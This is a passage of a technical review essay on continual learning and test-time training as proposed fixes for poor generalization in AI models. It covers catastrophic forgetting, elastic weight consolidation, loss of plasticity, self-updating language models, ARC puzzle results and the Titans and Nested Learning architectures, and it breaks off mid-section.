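# Continual learning and test-time training as proposed fixes for poor generalization in AI models

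## Catastrophic forgetting and continual-learning research, from 1989 to today

Continual learning and test-time training are two families of methods that let an AI model keep changing after its main training has ended. A neural network turns an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by gradient descent. They measure the network's error (the "loss") on a batch of examples, calculate which direction to move each weight to reduce that error, move all the weights a small step that way, and repeat this many thousands of times. For most models in use today, they then freeze the weights and release the model. According to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), training the old network further on new data usually works badly, because the new data have either too much effect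 or too little, so developers have mostly discarded the old network and trained a new one on the old and new data together. For a large language model, that can cost millions of dollars each time.

A frozen model eventually meets situations unlike its training data. It can adapt only through in-context learning, in which the user or the surrounding software puts examples or notes into the model's input and its answers adjust to them while its weights stay the same. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a chatbot's apparent memory of its users also works this way, with software storing notes in a separate database and feeding them back to the model later. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever are among those who see the lack of a deeper form of learning as a major obstacle. Some researchers hope that a model able to keep learning would also handle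 unfamiliar situations better.

### Three abilities and two kinds of test-time training

The hope that continual learning will fix poor generalization conflates three abilities. Stability is keeping the skills a model already has, plasticity is picking up new ones, and generalization is doing well on problems unlike those in its training while needing few examples to do so. A translation model that learns Finnish without losing any French has both stability and plasticity. But if it needed ten million sentence pairs to get there, and will need ten million more for Estonian, it generalizes no better than before. Conversely, a frozen model may handle an unfamiliar problem well and retain nothing from it. Most experiments in this field measure stability and plasticity, and a good score on either is weak evidence about generalization.

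The term "test-time training" (TTT) also has more than one meaning. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, use it for a procedure that builds a small temporary training set from the problem at hand, takes a few steps of gradient descent on it, answers with the updated weights, and then discards the update. This is per-task TTT, which became known through the ARC puzzles. In a footnote, they distinguish it from TTT in networks that process a text piece by piece while maintaining an internal state. Researchers in that line of work treat the state as a set of weights, and each update to it as a training step aimed at recalling what the network has processed. Google's Titans has a learned memory of this kind. Because its changes are temporary, per-task TTT cannot cause lasting forgetting, but it also carries nothing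 over from one problem to the next.

### Why new training overwrites old skills

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that involve the number one, such as 1 + 4, and then on sums that involve two. The network abruptly forgot the first set. They saw the same thing in a second experiment, modeled on a classic study of human memory, and Roger Ratcliff found it in networks of various types and sizes. French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999) credits McCloskey and Cohen's paper and Ratcliff's with bringing the problem to the field's attention. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), an overview of the research since then, describes humans as excellent continual learners and deep networks as almost entirely lacking the ability.

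Networks forget old sums because each weight contributes to many answers. During training on the twos, gradient descent computes the error on the twos only, so a step that improves 2 + 4 counts as an improvement even if it ruins 1 + 4. But this sharing also makes networks useful, because weights tuned on some sums can help a network get a sum right that it has never seen. A remedy that separates new learning from old may therefore also reduce the overlap that generalization depends on.

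### Replay, penalties and added weights

The most direct remedy is replay, in which the developer mixes examples from earlier tasks into the training data for the new one so that the training error is calculated on both. These examples can be saved from the earlier tasks or, as *Continual Sequence Modeling With Predictive Coding* notes, generated by a model of those tasks. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, call replay popular and effective but see a problem of scale, because the amount of replay needed grows with the amount of earlier training. A modern language model also goes through several rounds of training, each with something to preserve.

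Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, instead slowed down learning on the weights that matter most to earlier tasks. Their method is elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After training on task A, the developer records the value aᵢ of every weight and estimates its importance Fᵢ. The estimate uses Fisher information, a statistic for how sharply the model's predictions on task A react when that weight moves. Training on task B then minimizes

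L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − aᵢ)²

θ stands for all the weights, L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, and λ is a number the developer picks to set how much the old task counts relative to the new one. A weight that task A hardly uses has an Fᵢ near zero and can move freely, while moving an important one adds a large penalty to the loss. On a series of Atari games, Google DeepMind (2017) reported scores that rose steadily over 500 million frames of play as the method protected more games. The penalties accumulate as tasks are added, however, and *Life-long phishing attack detection using continual learning*, which applied EWC to spotting phishing attacks, reported difficulty keeping performance high on old tasks as their number grew.

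A developer can also keep the old weights unchanged and add new ones. For language models, this is usually done with a LoRA ("low-rank adaptation") adapter, which consists of two thin grids of weights whose product is added to an original grid. Training adjusts only the thin grids. For an original grid of 4,096 by 4,096, or nearly 17 million weights, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000, less than one percent as many. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly. But a small adapter can learn only a limited amount, and Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which LoRA forgot less than full retraining but also learned less.

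A model with a single weight w is enough to compare these remedies. Task A has the loss w², which is lowest at w = 0, and task B has the loss (w − 2)². Training on B alone moves w from 0 to 2 and raises the loss on A from 0 to 4. Adding an EWC penalty of 3w² to B's loss gives (w − 2)² + 3w², which is lowest at w = 0.5. The penalty keeps the loss on A down to 0.25 but leaves a loss of 2.25 on B. Replaying both tasks equally gives w = 1 and a loss of 1 on each. With an adapter, w stays at 0 and a separate weight, u = 2, is added to it for task B. Both losses are then zero, provided the task is identified so that u is added only for B.

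Real networks have millions or billions of weights, so the trade-off is rarely this stark, and EWC works by finding directions in which B can improve without making A much worse. But these calculations leave out any task C that the model has never seen. If C is best at w = −1, stopping at 0.5 instead of 2 cuts its loss from 9 to 2.25, but if C is best at w = 5, stopping at 0.5 raises its loss from 9 to 20.25. Preserving A uses no information about C, so whether it helps on C depends on luck or on how much the two tasks have in common.

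### Loss of plasticity

Continual learning can fail even when a network doesn't need to remember earlier tasks. Dohare and colleagues, a University of Alberta group that includes the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton, showed that standard networks gradually lose the ability to learn. They trained one network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two classes from the image collection ImageNet, such as cats and houses. ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow about half a million such pairs. For each pair, the network went through 1,200 small training images 250 times and was then tested on 200 new ones. The tasks get no harder and each test covers only the current pair, so a falling score means a falling ability to learn. The network scored up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, or worse. An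 earlier preprint, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reported a fall from 89% to 77%.

A second experiment ruled out forgetting in another way. The researchers trained a network on five classes of CIFAR-100 images, then added five more at a time while still training on all the old ones. At first the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes. Its performance began to decline after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch. In a third experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by trial and error. Even on ground that never changed, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode.

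Inside the networks, many units (the artificial neurons) had gone dormant or had become near copies of one another. Several popular training aids, among them the Adam optimizer and dropout, made matters worse. A penalty on large weights helped. The group's own remedy, continual backpropagation, is ordinary training plus a slow trickle of fresh units. Each unit has a running usefulness score u, which the algorithm updates at every step:

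u ← 0.99 u + 0.01 × |output of the unit| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

Continual backpropagation occasionally selects the lowest-scoring unit that has passed a minimum age, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. This barely changes the network's current behavior but restores a unit that can learn. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the algorithm replaced roughly one unit in the last layer every 200 updates, and the network no longer performed worse than one trained from scratch. On the image pairs, continual backpropagation outperformed every other method tested.

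This is strong evidence about plasticity in networks of modest size. The researchers acknowledge that the cost of training prevented a systematic study of large language models. The results are not evidence about the kind of generalization at issue here, since the test images came from the same two classes as the training images and each task supplied over a thousand labeled examples. It is also unclear how well the network would retain old tasks. A unit needed only for an old task would be inactive during later tasks, so its score would fall and the algorithm could then recycle it.

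### Language models that update themselves

Work on language models in 2025 and 2026 has mostly returned to the problem of forgetting. Part of that problem is choosing what to train on. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training material. Their system, SEAL, has the model read a passage and list its implications, which they call a "self-edit". SEAL fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on that list, then tests the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. It then trains the model on the self-edits that led to good results, so that the model learns to write better ones.

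A model with 7 billion weights had an accuracy of 32.7% before any update and 33.5% after training on the bare passage, so it learned almost nothing from the raw text. Training on implications written by the untrained model raised accuracy to 39.7%, compared with 46.3% for implications from the much larger GPT-4.1 and 47.0% for SEAL's own. When the researchers applied one update after another, accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse completely. They had not built in anything to prevent the decline. Scoring each trial edit also took 30 to 45 seconds because it required fine-tuning and testing a model.

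SEAL's one test of generalization used ARC puzzles, where the self-edit picks the settings for per-task TTT. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20% before. But the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the right settings were known to solve them, and settings designed by people scored 100%. The result shows that a model can learn to configure its own training, but not how well it would perform on unscreened puzzles. The self-edits are also narrow. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, observes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but both studies limit it to training data and settings for a fixed update procedure.

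Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, focused instead on which weights to change. Their model has a memory layer, a table of a million slots, and looks up a few dozen of them for each word or word fragment. Updating every slot the model looked up for a new fact still caused forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. So the researchers used TF-IDF, a formula from document search that ranks a word highly if it is frequent in one document and rare in the rest. They applied it to find the slots that the model uses heavily for the new material but seldom for ordinary text. They then trained only the few hundred highest-ranked slots and froze everything else.

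They then taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence. Full fine-tuning, LoRA and the sparse method all learned the facts about equally well, but the score on NaturalQuestions, a separate question-answering test, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates. The experiment tested little generalization beyond a change of wording, since the model saw each fact in several paraphrases and then answered a question about it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that looking facts up in a database is the natural solution today, and that they would need to extend the results to reasoning and coding. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) has since added such memory layers to models trained without them. It also found quick learning with minimal forgetting, while full fine-tuning learned little and badly damaged performance on grade-school mathematics.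 Like the earlier work, it tested fact learning and retention.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, changed where the training signal comes from. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning pushes a model to reproduce an expert's answers word for word, which can drag it a long way from its existing habits. In self-distillation one model plays two parts. The "student" sees only the question x and writes an answer. The "teacher" is the same model (or, in practice, a running average of its recent weights) with an expert's demonstration c in its input. Training then shrinks the difference between the two sets of word probabilities, along the answer that the student itself wrote:

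loss = D( π(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c) )

where π denotes the model's probabilities and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions lie. Because the teacher is so close a relative of the student, its corrections are gentle. On one task the teacher lay about half as far from the original model as a supervised fine-tuned model did (0.68 against 1.26 on this measure).

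The table shows Shenfeld and colleagues' measurements on a 7-billion-weight model. In each cell, the left number is accuracy on the new skill, and the right number is the average over six older benchmarks.

| New skill | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1 / 65.5 | 66.2 / 53.4 | 70.2 / 64.5 |
| Use of software tools | 42.9 / 65.5 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 70.6 / 65.4 |
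| Medical questions | 30.1 / 65.5 | 35.5 / 60.2 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

The model also learned all three skills in sequence and kept the earlier ones, whereas with supervised fine-tuning it lost each skill as it moved on to the next. Some losses don't show up in the averages. After the science training, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 74.3 to 66.8, compared with 35.3 after supervised fine-tuning.

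Of these studies, the one by Shenfeld and colleagues comes nearest to measuring generalization on new knowledge. They trained the model on articles about natural disasters of 2025, which it could not have known about, and then asked indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year. The model answered 98% of these questions correctly after self-distillation and 80% after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers call the questions "out-of-distribution", and the results do show that the model could use the facts beyond the exact wording of the training questions. But every answer depended on facts that the model had just studied at length, and a model given the right article in its input scored 100%.

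That comparison points to a limit of self-distillation: the teacher's advantage comes entirely from in-context learning, so the method moves into the weights something the model could already do when shown a demonstration. Its results therefore depend on the model's size. On the science questions, self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning at 3 billion weights, but four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. It also struggled to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step, and training took about four times as long. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) has since examined how related forms of self-distillation fail in models that already reason at length.

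None of these experiments tests whether a system gets better at a kind of work by doing it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the field's tests in general for this omission and offers a benchmark of six domains, from software engineering to forecasting disease outbreaks. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure labels. If it works out the labeling early, it can answer later questions with far fewer queries, until a reorganization halfway through makes part of its knowledge obsolete. To separate learning from prior ability, each system runs twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every question. The difference is its "gain", expressed as a share of the improvement that was still possible.

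The best system, with a gain of 25.4%, was Claude Sonnet 4.6 (since superseded), given the whole task history in its input and no special memory. The same model with a notepad it maintained itself gained 18.2%, and ACE, a dedicated memory system, gained 8.6% at the highest cost. All these systems learn through their input, with frozen weights, so the benchmark has not yet tested what weight updates such as SEAL's or self-distillation would add. It also measures improvement within one environment, which is closer to plasticity than to handling an unfamiliar environment. Even within one environment, agents often kept relying on early mistaken assumptions about the database after feedback had shown that their answers were wrong.

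## Test-time training on the ARC puzzles, from 2023 to 2026

Most of the evidence that weight updates help a model with unfamiliar problems comes from the ARC family of puzzles. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now known as ARC-AGI-1), in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns skills its developers did not prepare it for. Each puzzle has a few pairs of colored grids, typically three, in which the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. It gets two attempts, and an attempt fails if even one cell is wrong, in a grid of up to 900 cells.

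Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorized solutions help little. The rules require only notions that small children already have, such as what an object is and how to count, and no language or factual knowledge. Two people who tried the 100 private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, but the average participant in a larger study solved 60.2% of the public evaluation puzzles.

Language models did far worse. OpenAI's GPT-3 solved none of the public puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reported that no model with frozen weights had scored above 11% by predicting the output grid directly. The paper took this as proof that frozen models cannot generalize to novel tasks. But its leaderboard lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% and OpenAI's o1-preview at 18% on 100 "semi-private" puzzles, both with frozen weights and a plain prompt. Frozen models also did much better when they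 wrote programs instead of grids. Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% by having GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs per puzzle and testing them on the example pairs. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence that a single direct guess works poorly than that frozen models cannot generalize.

### The first test-time training on ARC

Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, of the team MindsAI, were the first to use test-time training (TTT) on ARC, in 2023. In *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, Cole and Osman (2025) measured its effect on the private puzzles. A language model they had trained extensively on ARC-style puzzles scored 5% when it answered directly. Having it answer rotated and flipped copies of each puzzle and taking a vote among the answers raised the score to 13%, and adding TTT raised it to 39%. A larger model with about a tenth of the ARC training started higher, at 10%,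 but reached only 26% with both techniques. Cole and Osman conclude that extensive training on ARC puzzles beforehand is still necessary.

### How the method works

Akyürek and colleagues at MIT published a detailed version of the method in November 2024. They first fine-tuned a Llama language model on synthetic puzzles to strengthen its abstract reasoning. Then, for each test puzzle, they built a small training set from the puzzle's own examples.

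Suppose a puzzle has three example pairs, A, B and C, and its rule is to slide the blue square to the right edge of the grid. The model does not have the answer to the test input, but it does have the outputs of A, B and C. Leaving out one pair at a time gives three smaller puzzles with known answers:

- given A and B, predict the output of C;
- given A and C, predict the output of B;
- given B and C, predict the output of A.

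Swapping the order of the two given pairs brings the number of training examples to six. Each has eight orientations, counting rotations and mirror images, which makes 48. Shuffling the ten colors multiplies that by up to 3.6 million, easily enough to fill the 250 training examples the researchers allowed per puzzle. In a copy turned a quarter clockwise, the blue square slides to the bottom edge, and after a color change it may be red. Because the rule varies from copy to copy, the model has to infer it from the two given pairs.

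The training loss counts errors on the held-out output and on every given output after the first. With A and B given, it is

loss = −log p(y_C | x_A, y_A, x_B, y_B, x_C) − log p(y_B | x_A, y_A, x_B)

where x and y are input and output grids and p is the model's probability for the correct grid. The output of A does not count, because nobody could infer the rule before seeing an example. A few steps of gradient descent on this loss adjust a LoRA adapter, and every puzzle gets its own.

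The updated model then attempts several transformed versions of the test puzzle, and the software reverses the transformation on each answer. The software keeps the three most frequent answers from each kind of transformation and submits the two most frequent among those.

### Results and ablations

On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, TTT and voting together raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion weights from 18.3% to 47.1%. The same procedure reached 53.0% when it started from a model that a separate project, BARC, had trained on its own synthetic puzzles. Adding BARC's program-writing model raised the score to about 62% (the paper gives both 61.9% and 62.8%), close to the human average. On the semi-private puzzles, however, the combined system scored 47.5%, about 15 points lower. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that those puzzles may differ more from the training data. Chollet and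 colleagues treat a gap of more than ten points between the two sets as overfitting.

The MIT group tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time, using a model with 1 billion weights and a sample of 80 puzzles. The paper gives the overall gain as "5% → 29%", but it also describes a drop of 11 puzzles as 38%, which is correct only if the full method solved 29 puzzles, or 36% of the sample. The table therefore gives numbers of puzzles.

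| Version of the method | Puzzles solved, of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| Loss on the held-out output only | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Training on single pairs, with no other pairs given | 18 |
| No rotations, flips or color changes in training | 13 |
| No TTT | 5 |

Without the transformed copies, TTT added 8 puzzles instead of 24. Training on single pairs also did badly, probably in part because a rotated pair on its own doesn't show which version of the rule applies. The shared adapter's result resembles the interference between tasks in continual learning. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that training on different puzzles pushed the same weights in conflicting directions.

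They also tried TTT on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, mostly in ordinary language. They had ten examples per task, with no rotated or flipped copies, and did no preliminary fine-tuning on synthetic tasks. Average accuracy was 50.5% with the examples only in the model's input, and TTT raised it to 57.8%. The tasks that improved most included matching parentheses and putting adjectives in their natural order. On evaluating true-or-false expressions, which takes explicit step-by-step computation, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Sharing one adapter across all the tasks helped this time, since training on one logic task improved performance on a similar one.

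### The winners of the 2024 contest

MindsAI had the highest score in the 2024 ARC Prize, 55.5% on the private puzzles, but could not win because it chose not to publish its system. The ARChitects won first prize with 53.5%. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) describes the ARChitects' approach, which also fine-tunes an adapter on each puzzle but puts much more work into finding and choosing an answer.

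Their model writes a grid one cell at a time. Rather than sampling a few complete grids, the software explores the possible continuations and abandons a partial grid once its probability falls below a threshold, 9% in the main experiments. It does this for 16 transformed versions of the puzzle and collects the surviving answers. The same model then scores every candidate s under 16 new transformations, and the software multiplies the probabilities:

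score(s) = p₁(s) × p₂(s) × … × p₁₆(s)

Multiplying the probabilities penalizes an answer that has a low probability in even one version. With three versions, a candidate with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 scores about 0.008, while one with 0.5 in all three scores 0.125, despite its lower average.

The ARChitects measured the effect of TTT separately from the rest of their system, which the MIT group did not do in its main result. On the public puzzles, their 8-billion-weight model scored 18.3% before TTT and 44.5% after it. The additional search and scoring raised the score to 71.6%, so TTT accounts for about half of the total improvement. TTT took 51 seconds per puzzle on a consumer graphics card.

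### Whether the gains amount to generalization

Per-task TTT meets part of the definition of generalization, because the system gets a puzzle with a new rule and only a few examples of it. The improvement also depends on what the examples teach. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports that the gain from TTT on ARC-AGI-1 vanished when the model trained on demonstrations with wrong outputs. TTT must therefore do more than familiarize the model with the look of the grids, though training on wrong answers would probably hurt almost any method.

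It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the model itself. In the MIT ablations, two thirds of the additional puzzles solved with TTT were due to the transformed copies, which rely on the researchers already knowing that a rotated or recolored ARC puzzle is still valid. Few practical problems have so many known harmless changes. On BIG-Bench Hard, the only such change was reordering the examples, and the gain was 7.3 points.

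Earlier training on similar puzzles also makes scores harder to interpret. Franzen and colleagues warn of "conceptual leakage", in which synthetic training puzzles happen to contain the ideas behind the test puzzles, making the test easier than intended. For their paper, they trained only on puzzles from RE-ARC, a program that generates new examples of the 400 public training puzzles without introducing new rules. Cole and Osman defend heavier training. They argue that it gives the model habits that people bring to the puzzles, such as preferring simple rules and checking a guess against every example, rather than leaking solutions. It is hard to tell from scores alone which view is right, since both predict that more ARC training will help.

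Nor does the system get better with practice. Because it discards each adapter, it starts the fifty-first puzzle exactly as it started the first.

CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, is the best counterexample to the claim that TTT only adjusts what pretraining supplied. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the system starts each puzzle with a network of 76,000 random weights and trains it on that puzzle alone. Gradient descent searches for the shortest description of the known grids. Roughly, the description consists of a compact code from which the network generates the grids, plus corrections wherever the output is wrong. A rule that explains every example keeps both parts short, and the network uses the same rule to fill in the missing output. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, at about 20 minutes each. Its score is well below those of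 the other TTT systems, but it shows that training on a handful of examples can uncover some rules without pretraining. The system still depends on its designers' knowledge, which they supplied by building symmetries into the network's structure instead of its training data.

Other small systems fall between these extremes. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights and repeatedly revises a draft answer. It reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on the training puzzles and the test puzzles' examples together, so that what it learned from one puzzle could help with another. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) treated the grids as images and combined TTT with built-in assumptions about space, for example that a shape stays the same when it moves.

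Such systems are hard to compare. According to *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026), a model that learns a puzzle from scratch with hundreds of variants faces a different task from a pretrained model that gets a dozen, so the test-time training procedure is part of the test.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the rise of frozen reasoning models

In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues predicted that TTT would become the main way for language models to handle tasks outside their pretraining. Frozen models overtook it on ARC-AGI-1 within weeks. According to Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, OpenAI's o3-preview, which reasons at length in words before it answers, scored 75.7% at $200 per puzzle. Berman later reached 79.6% at $8.42 per puzzle by having another frozen model, Grok-4, write instructions in plain English, test them on the examples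 and improve the best ones. This method also adapts to each puzzle, but it changes the instructions rather than the model's weights.

ARC-AGI-2, released in early 2025, has the same format but more complex rules. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. TTT systems again took the top places in the annual contest, but their scores were much lower. The winner, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private puzzles, followed by the ARChitects with 16.53% and MindsAI with 12.64%. NVARC's two members, both at NVIDIA, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights. They built on the ARChitects' 2024 system, added parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model and generated large amounts of synthetic training data. Systems with little or no pretraining did worse, with CompressARC scoring 4% and the Tiny Recursive Model 8%. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*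 (2025), a version of the Tiny Recursive Model that scored 10% on public puzzles reached 6.67% on semi-private ones after fine-tuning on their examples under contest conditions.

ARC Prize (2025), the organization that runs the contest, also published results for commercial models:

| System | Weights during the test | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | updated | 24.03% | $0.20 |
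| Gemini 3 Pro | frozen | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | frozen | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement software | frozen | 54% | about $30 |

The table shows that weight updates are not necessary for good performance on these puzzles. It doesn't show that frozen weights are better, because NVARC had to run without internet access on modest hardware, while the commercial models had much larger budgets. Some of the puzzles can also be solved without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program that uses only a search guided by hand-written patterns and scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Combined with NVARC, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, so the two methods solve partly different puzzles.

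By late 2025, it was also doubtful that the puzzles were still unfamiliar to the models. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly matched numbers to ARC's colors in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data were well represented in the model and that both versions of the benchmark were probably affected by a new kind of overfitting. In this kind, the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough for broad training to help. ARC Prize could not tell how large this effect was. The same concern applies to TTT systems that train on large collections of synthetic puzzles.

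### The 2026 results

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the private puzzles for 2026 and announced that the 2026 contest would be the benchmark's last official one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the target when the results came out on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, almost four times the previous year's winning score. Tufa Labs, whose core research team is MindsAI, came second. A model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

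These results show that an offline system can solve most of ARC-AGI-2, but not whether TTT is responsible. Faisal attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", and the second term could cover weight updates, search or longer reasoning. Neither Faisal's article nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) specifies which of the four teams updated weights during the test, or how many points this added. Without a comparison like the ARChitects' 18.3% and 44.5%, the winning scores are not evidence for or against TTT.

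A plausible alternative explanation is that open models that reason at length have become small enough to run under the contest's rules. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, can generate about 21 million tokens (words or word fragments) in the 12 hours allowed on four graphics processors. That is 62,000 tokens per test input, enough for one long attempt but not two. A team has an average of three minutes for each of the 240 hidden puzzles, and any time spent on TTT leaves less for reasoning.

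## Titans, Nested Learning and related models that learn while reading, 2024 to 2026

Per-task TTT needs a task with worked examples to train on. In another group of designs, the model trains on any text as it reads, updating some of its weights every few words or every few thousand. Their developers first wanted a memory for long inputs that used fewer computing resources, and later presented the same idea as a way to achieve continual learning.

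Most language models are transformers, which relate words through attention. For each new token, attention computes a query, compares it with a key stored for every earlier token, and blends the values stored with the best-matching keys. This keeps every detail of the input available. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many, and the model loses anything that no longer fits in its input. Recurrent networks, the main alternative, compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size. The computation per token stays constant, but a small state cannot hold much of a long text.

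### How Titans memorizes

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, made the state a small neural network, M, which trains as the model reads. The model turns each token into a key k and a value v, as attention does. Instead of storing the pair, it trains M to output v when given k. For token number t, the update is

ℓₜ(M) = ‖M(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

Sₜ = ηₜ Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ ∇ℓₜ(Mₜ₋₁)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

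The loss ℓₜ is the squared error of M's output. The researchers call its gradient ∇ℓₜ "surprise" because it is large when the pair is unlike what M has stored. The step size θₜ sets the weight of the new surprise. The momentum Sₜ combines this surprise with a share ηₜ of the previous step, so that tokens following a surprising one also affect the memory. αₜ is the share of the old memory that decays. To recall something, the model feeds M a query and uses the output, without changing any weights.

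Suppose M is a single number, so that its answer to k is M × k, and suppose θ is 0.25 and there is no momentum. M starts at 0, and the model reads a token with k = 1 and v = 1. The loss is (M − 1)², its gradient is −2, and M moves to 0.5. When the same pair appears again, the gradient is only −1, and M moves to 0.75. The next token is unrelated, with k = 0 and v = 0. Its gradient is zero, but a 10% decay at this step lowers M to 0.675.

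With momentum (η = 0.5), M would have reached 1 after the second token. But half of that step would have carried over to the unrelated token and pushed M to 1.15, past the right answer. Titans therefore computes η from each token, and can learn to set it near zero when the subject changes. Ordinary training sets the weights that compute η, θ, α, keys, values and queries. These weights are then frozen, and only M changes during use.

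The version of Titans that did best on long inputs splits a text into segments. It queries the memory with each segment, runs attention over the results and the segment together, and then trains the memory on attention's output.

### Titans' benchmarks and an independent test

Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 170 million to 760 million weights on 15 to 30 billion tokens. At the largest size, the two best versions of Titans averaged 52.5% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 48.6% for a standard transformer and 51.4% for the best competing model, which combined attention with a recurrent network.

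The differences were much larger on "needle in a haystack" tests, in which a model must retrieve a fact hidden in a long, irrelevant text. On the hardest version, with texts of 16,000 tokens, four times the length used in training, Titans scored 95.2% and three recurrent models scored zero. The comparison did not include an ordinary transformer. On BABILong, which requires combining facts scattered through very long documents, a small Titans model outperformed GPT-4. The Titans model had been fine-tuned on the benchmark's tasks and GPT-4 had not, but Titans also led in a separate comparison without fine-tuning.

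Removing the decay term from the update rule lowered accuracy on long inputs from 92.7% to 85.6%, and removing momentum lowered it to 87.1%. These tests don't show how much of the performance comes from updating the memory during use. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) raised this objection in *Titans Revisited*. Google had published no code, so they built a small version of the model and tested it on short inputs of 128 to 512 tokens. The memory helped when the model had to process an input in pieces. On film recommendations, it raised the ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, just below the 0.45 of an established system.

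Di Nepi and colleagues then froze the rest of the network and kept training only the memory. After 50 passes through the data, scores on predicting hidden words had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further training slowly lowered them. They suspect that the frozen parts no longer matched the changing memory. Their models predicted only about 5% of the hidden words correctly, so this is weak evidence about Titans at full size. Still, the same kind of memory that helped a model use earlier parts of its input did not improve performance on the task when it was trained alone.

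### Nested Learning and Hope

In Titans, M changes constantly and everything else stays fixed after training. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes models with parts that update at a range of speeds. It claims that a model's architecture and the optimizer that trains it are the same kind of thing, because both consist of memories that compress what they receive. These memories differ in what they receive and how often they update.

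Training with momentum is their simplest example:

m ← m + η ∇L(W)

W ← W − m

Here W is the model's weights, L the training loss and η the step size. The momentum m is a memory of past gradients, and W is a slower memory that learns from m. Attention can also be described as a memory, one that stores tokens and updates at every step. In this view, pretraining is learning from an extremely long input, and in-context learning is the same process at a level that updates more often. A standard transformer has only the two extremes of update speed. Attention adapts to every token, while the feedforward layers, which hold most of what the model learned in pretraining, never change during use. The researchers compare this to a form of amnesia in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form lasting new ones.

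Their continuum memory system fills the gap with a chain of feedforward blocks:

y = F₃(F₂(F₁(x)))

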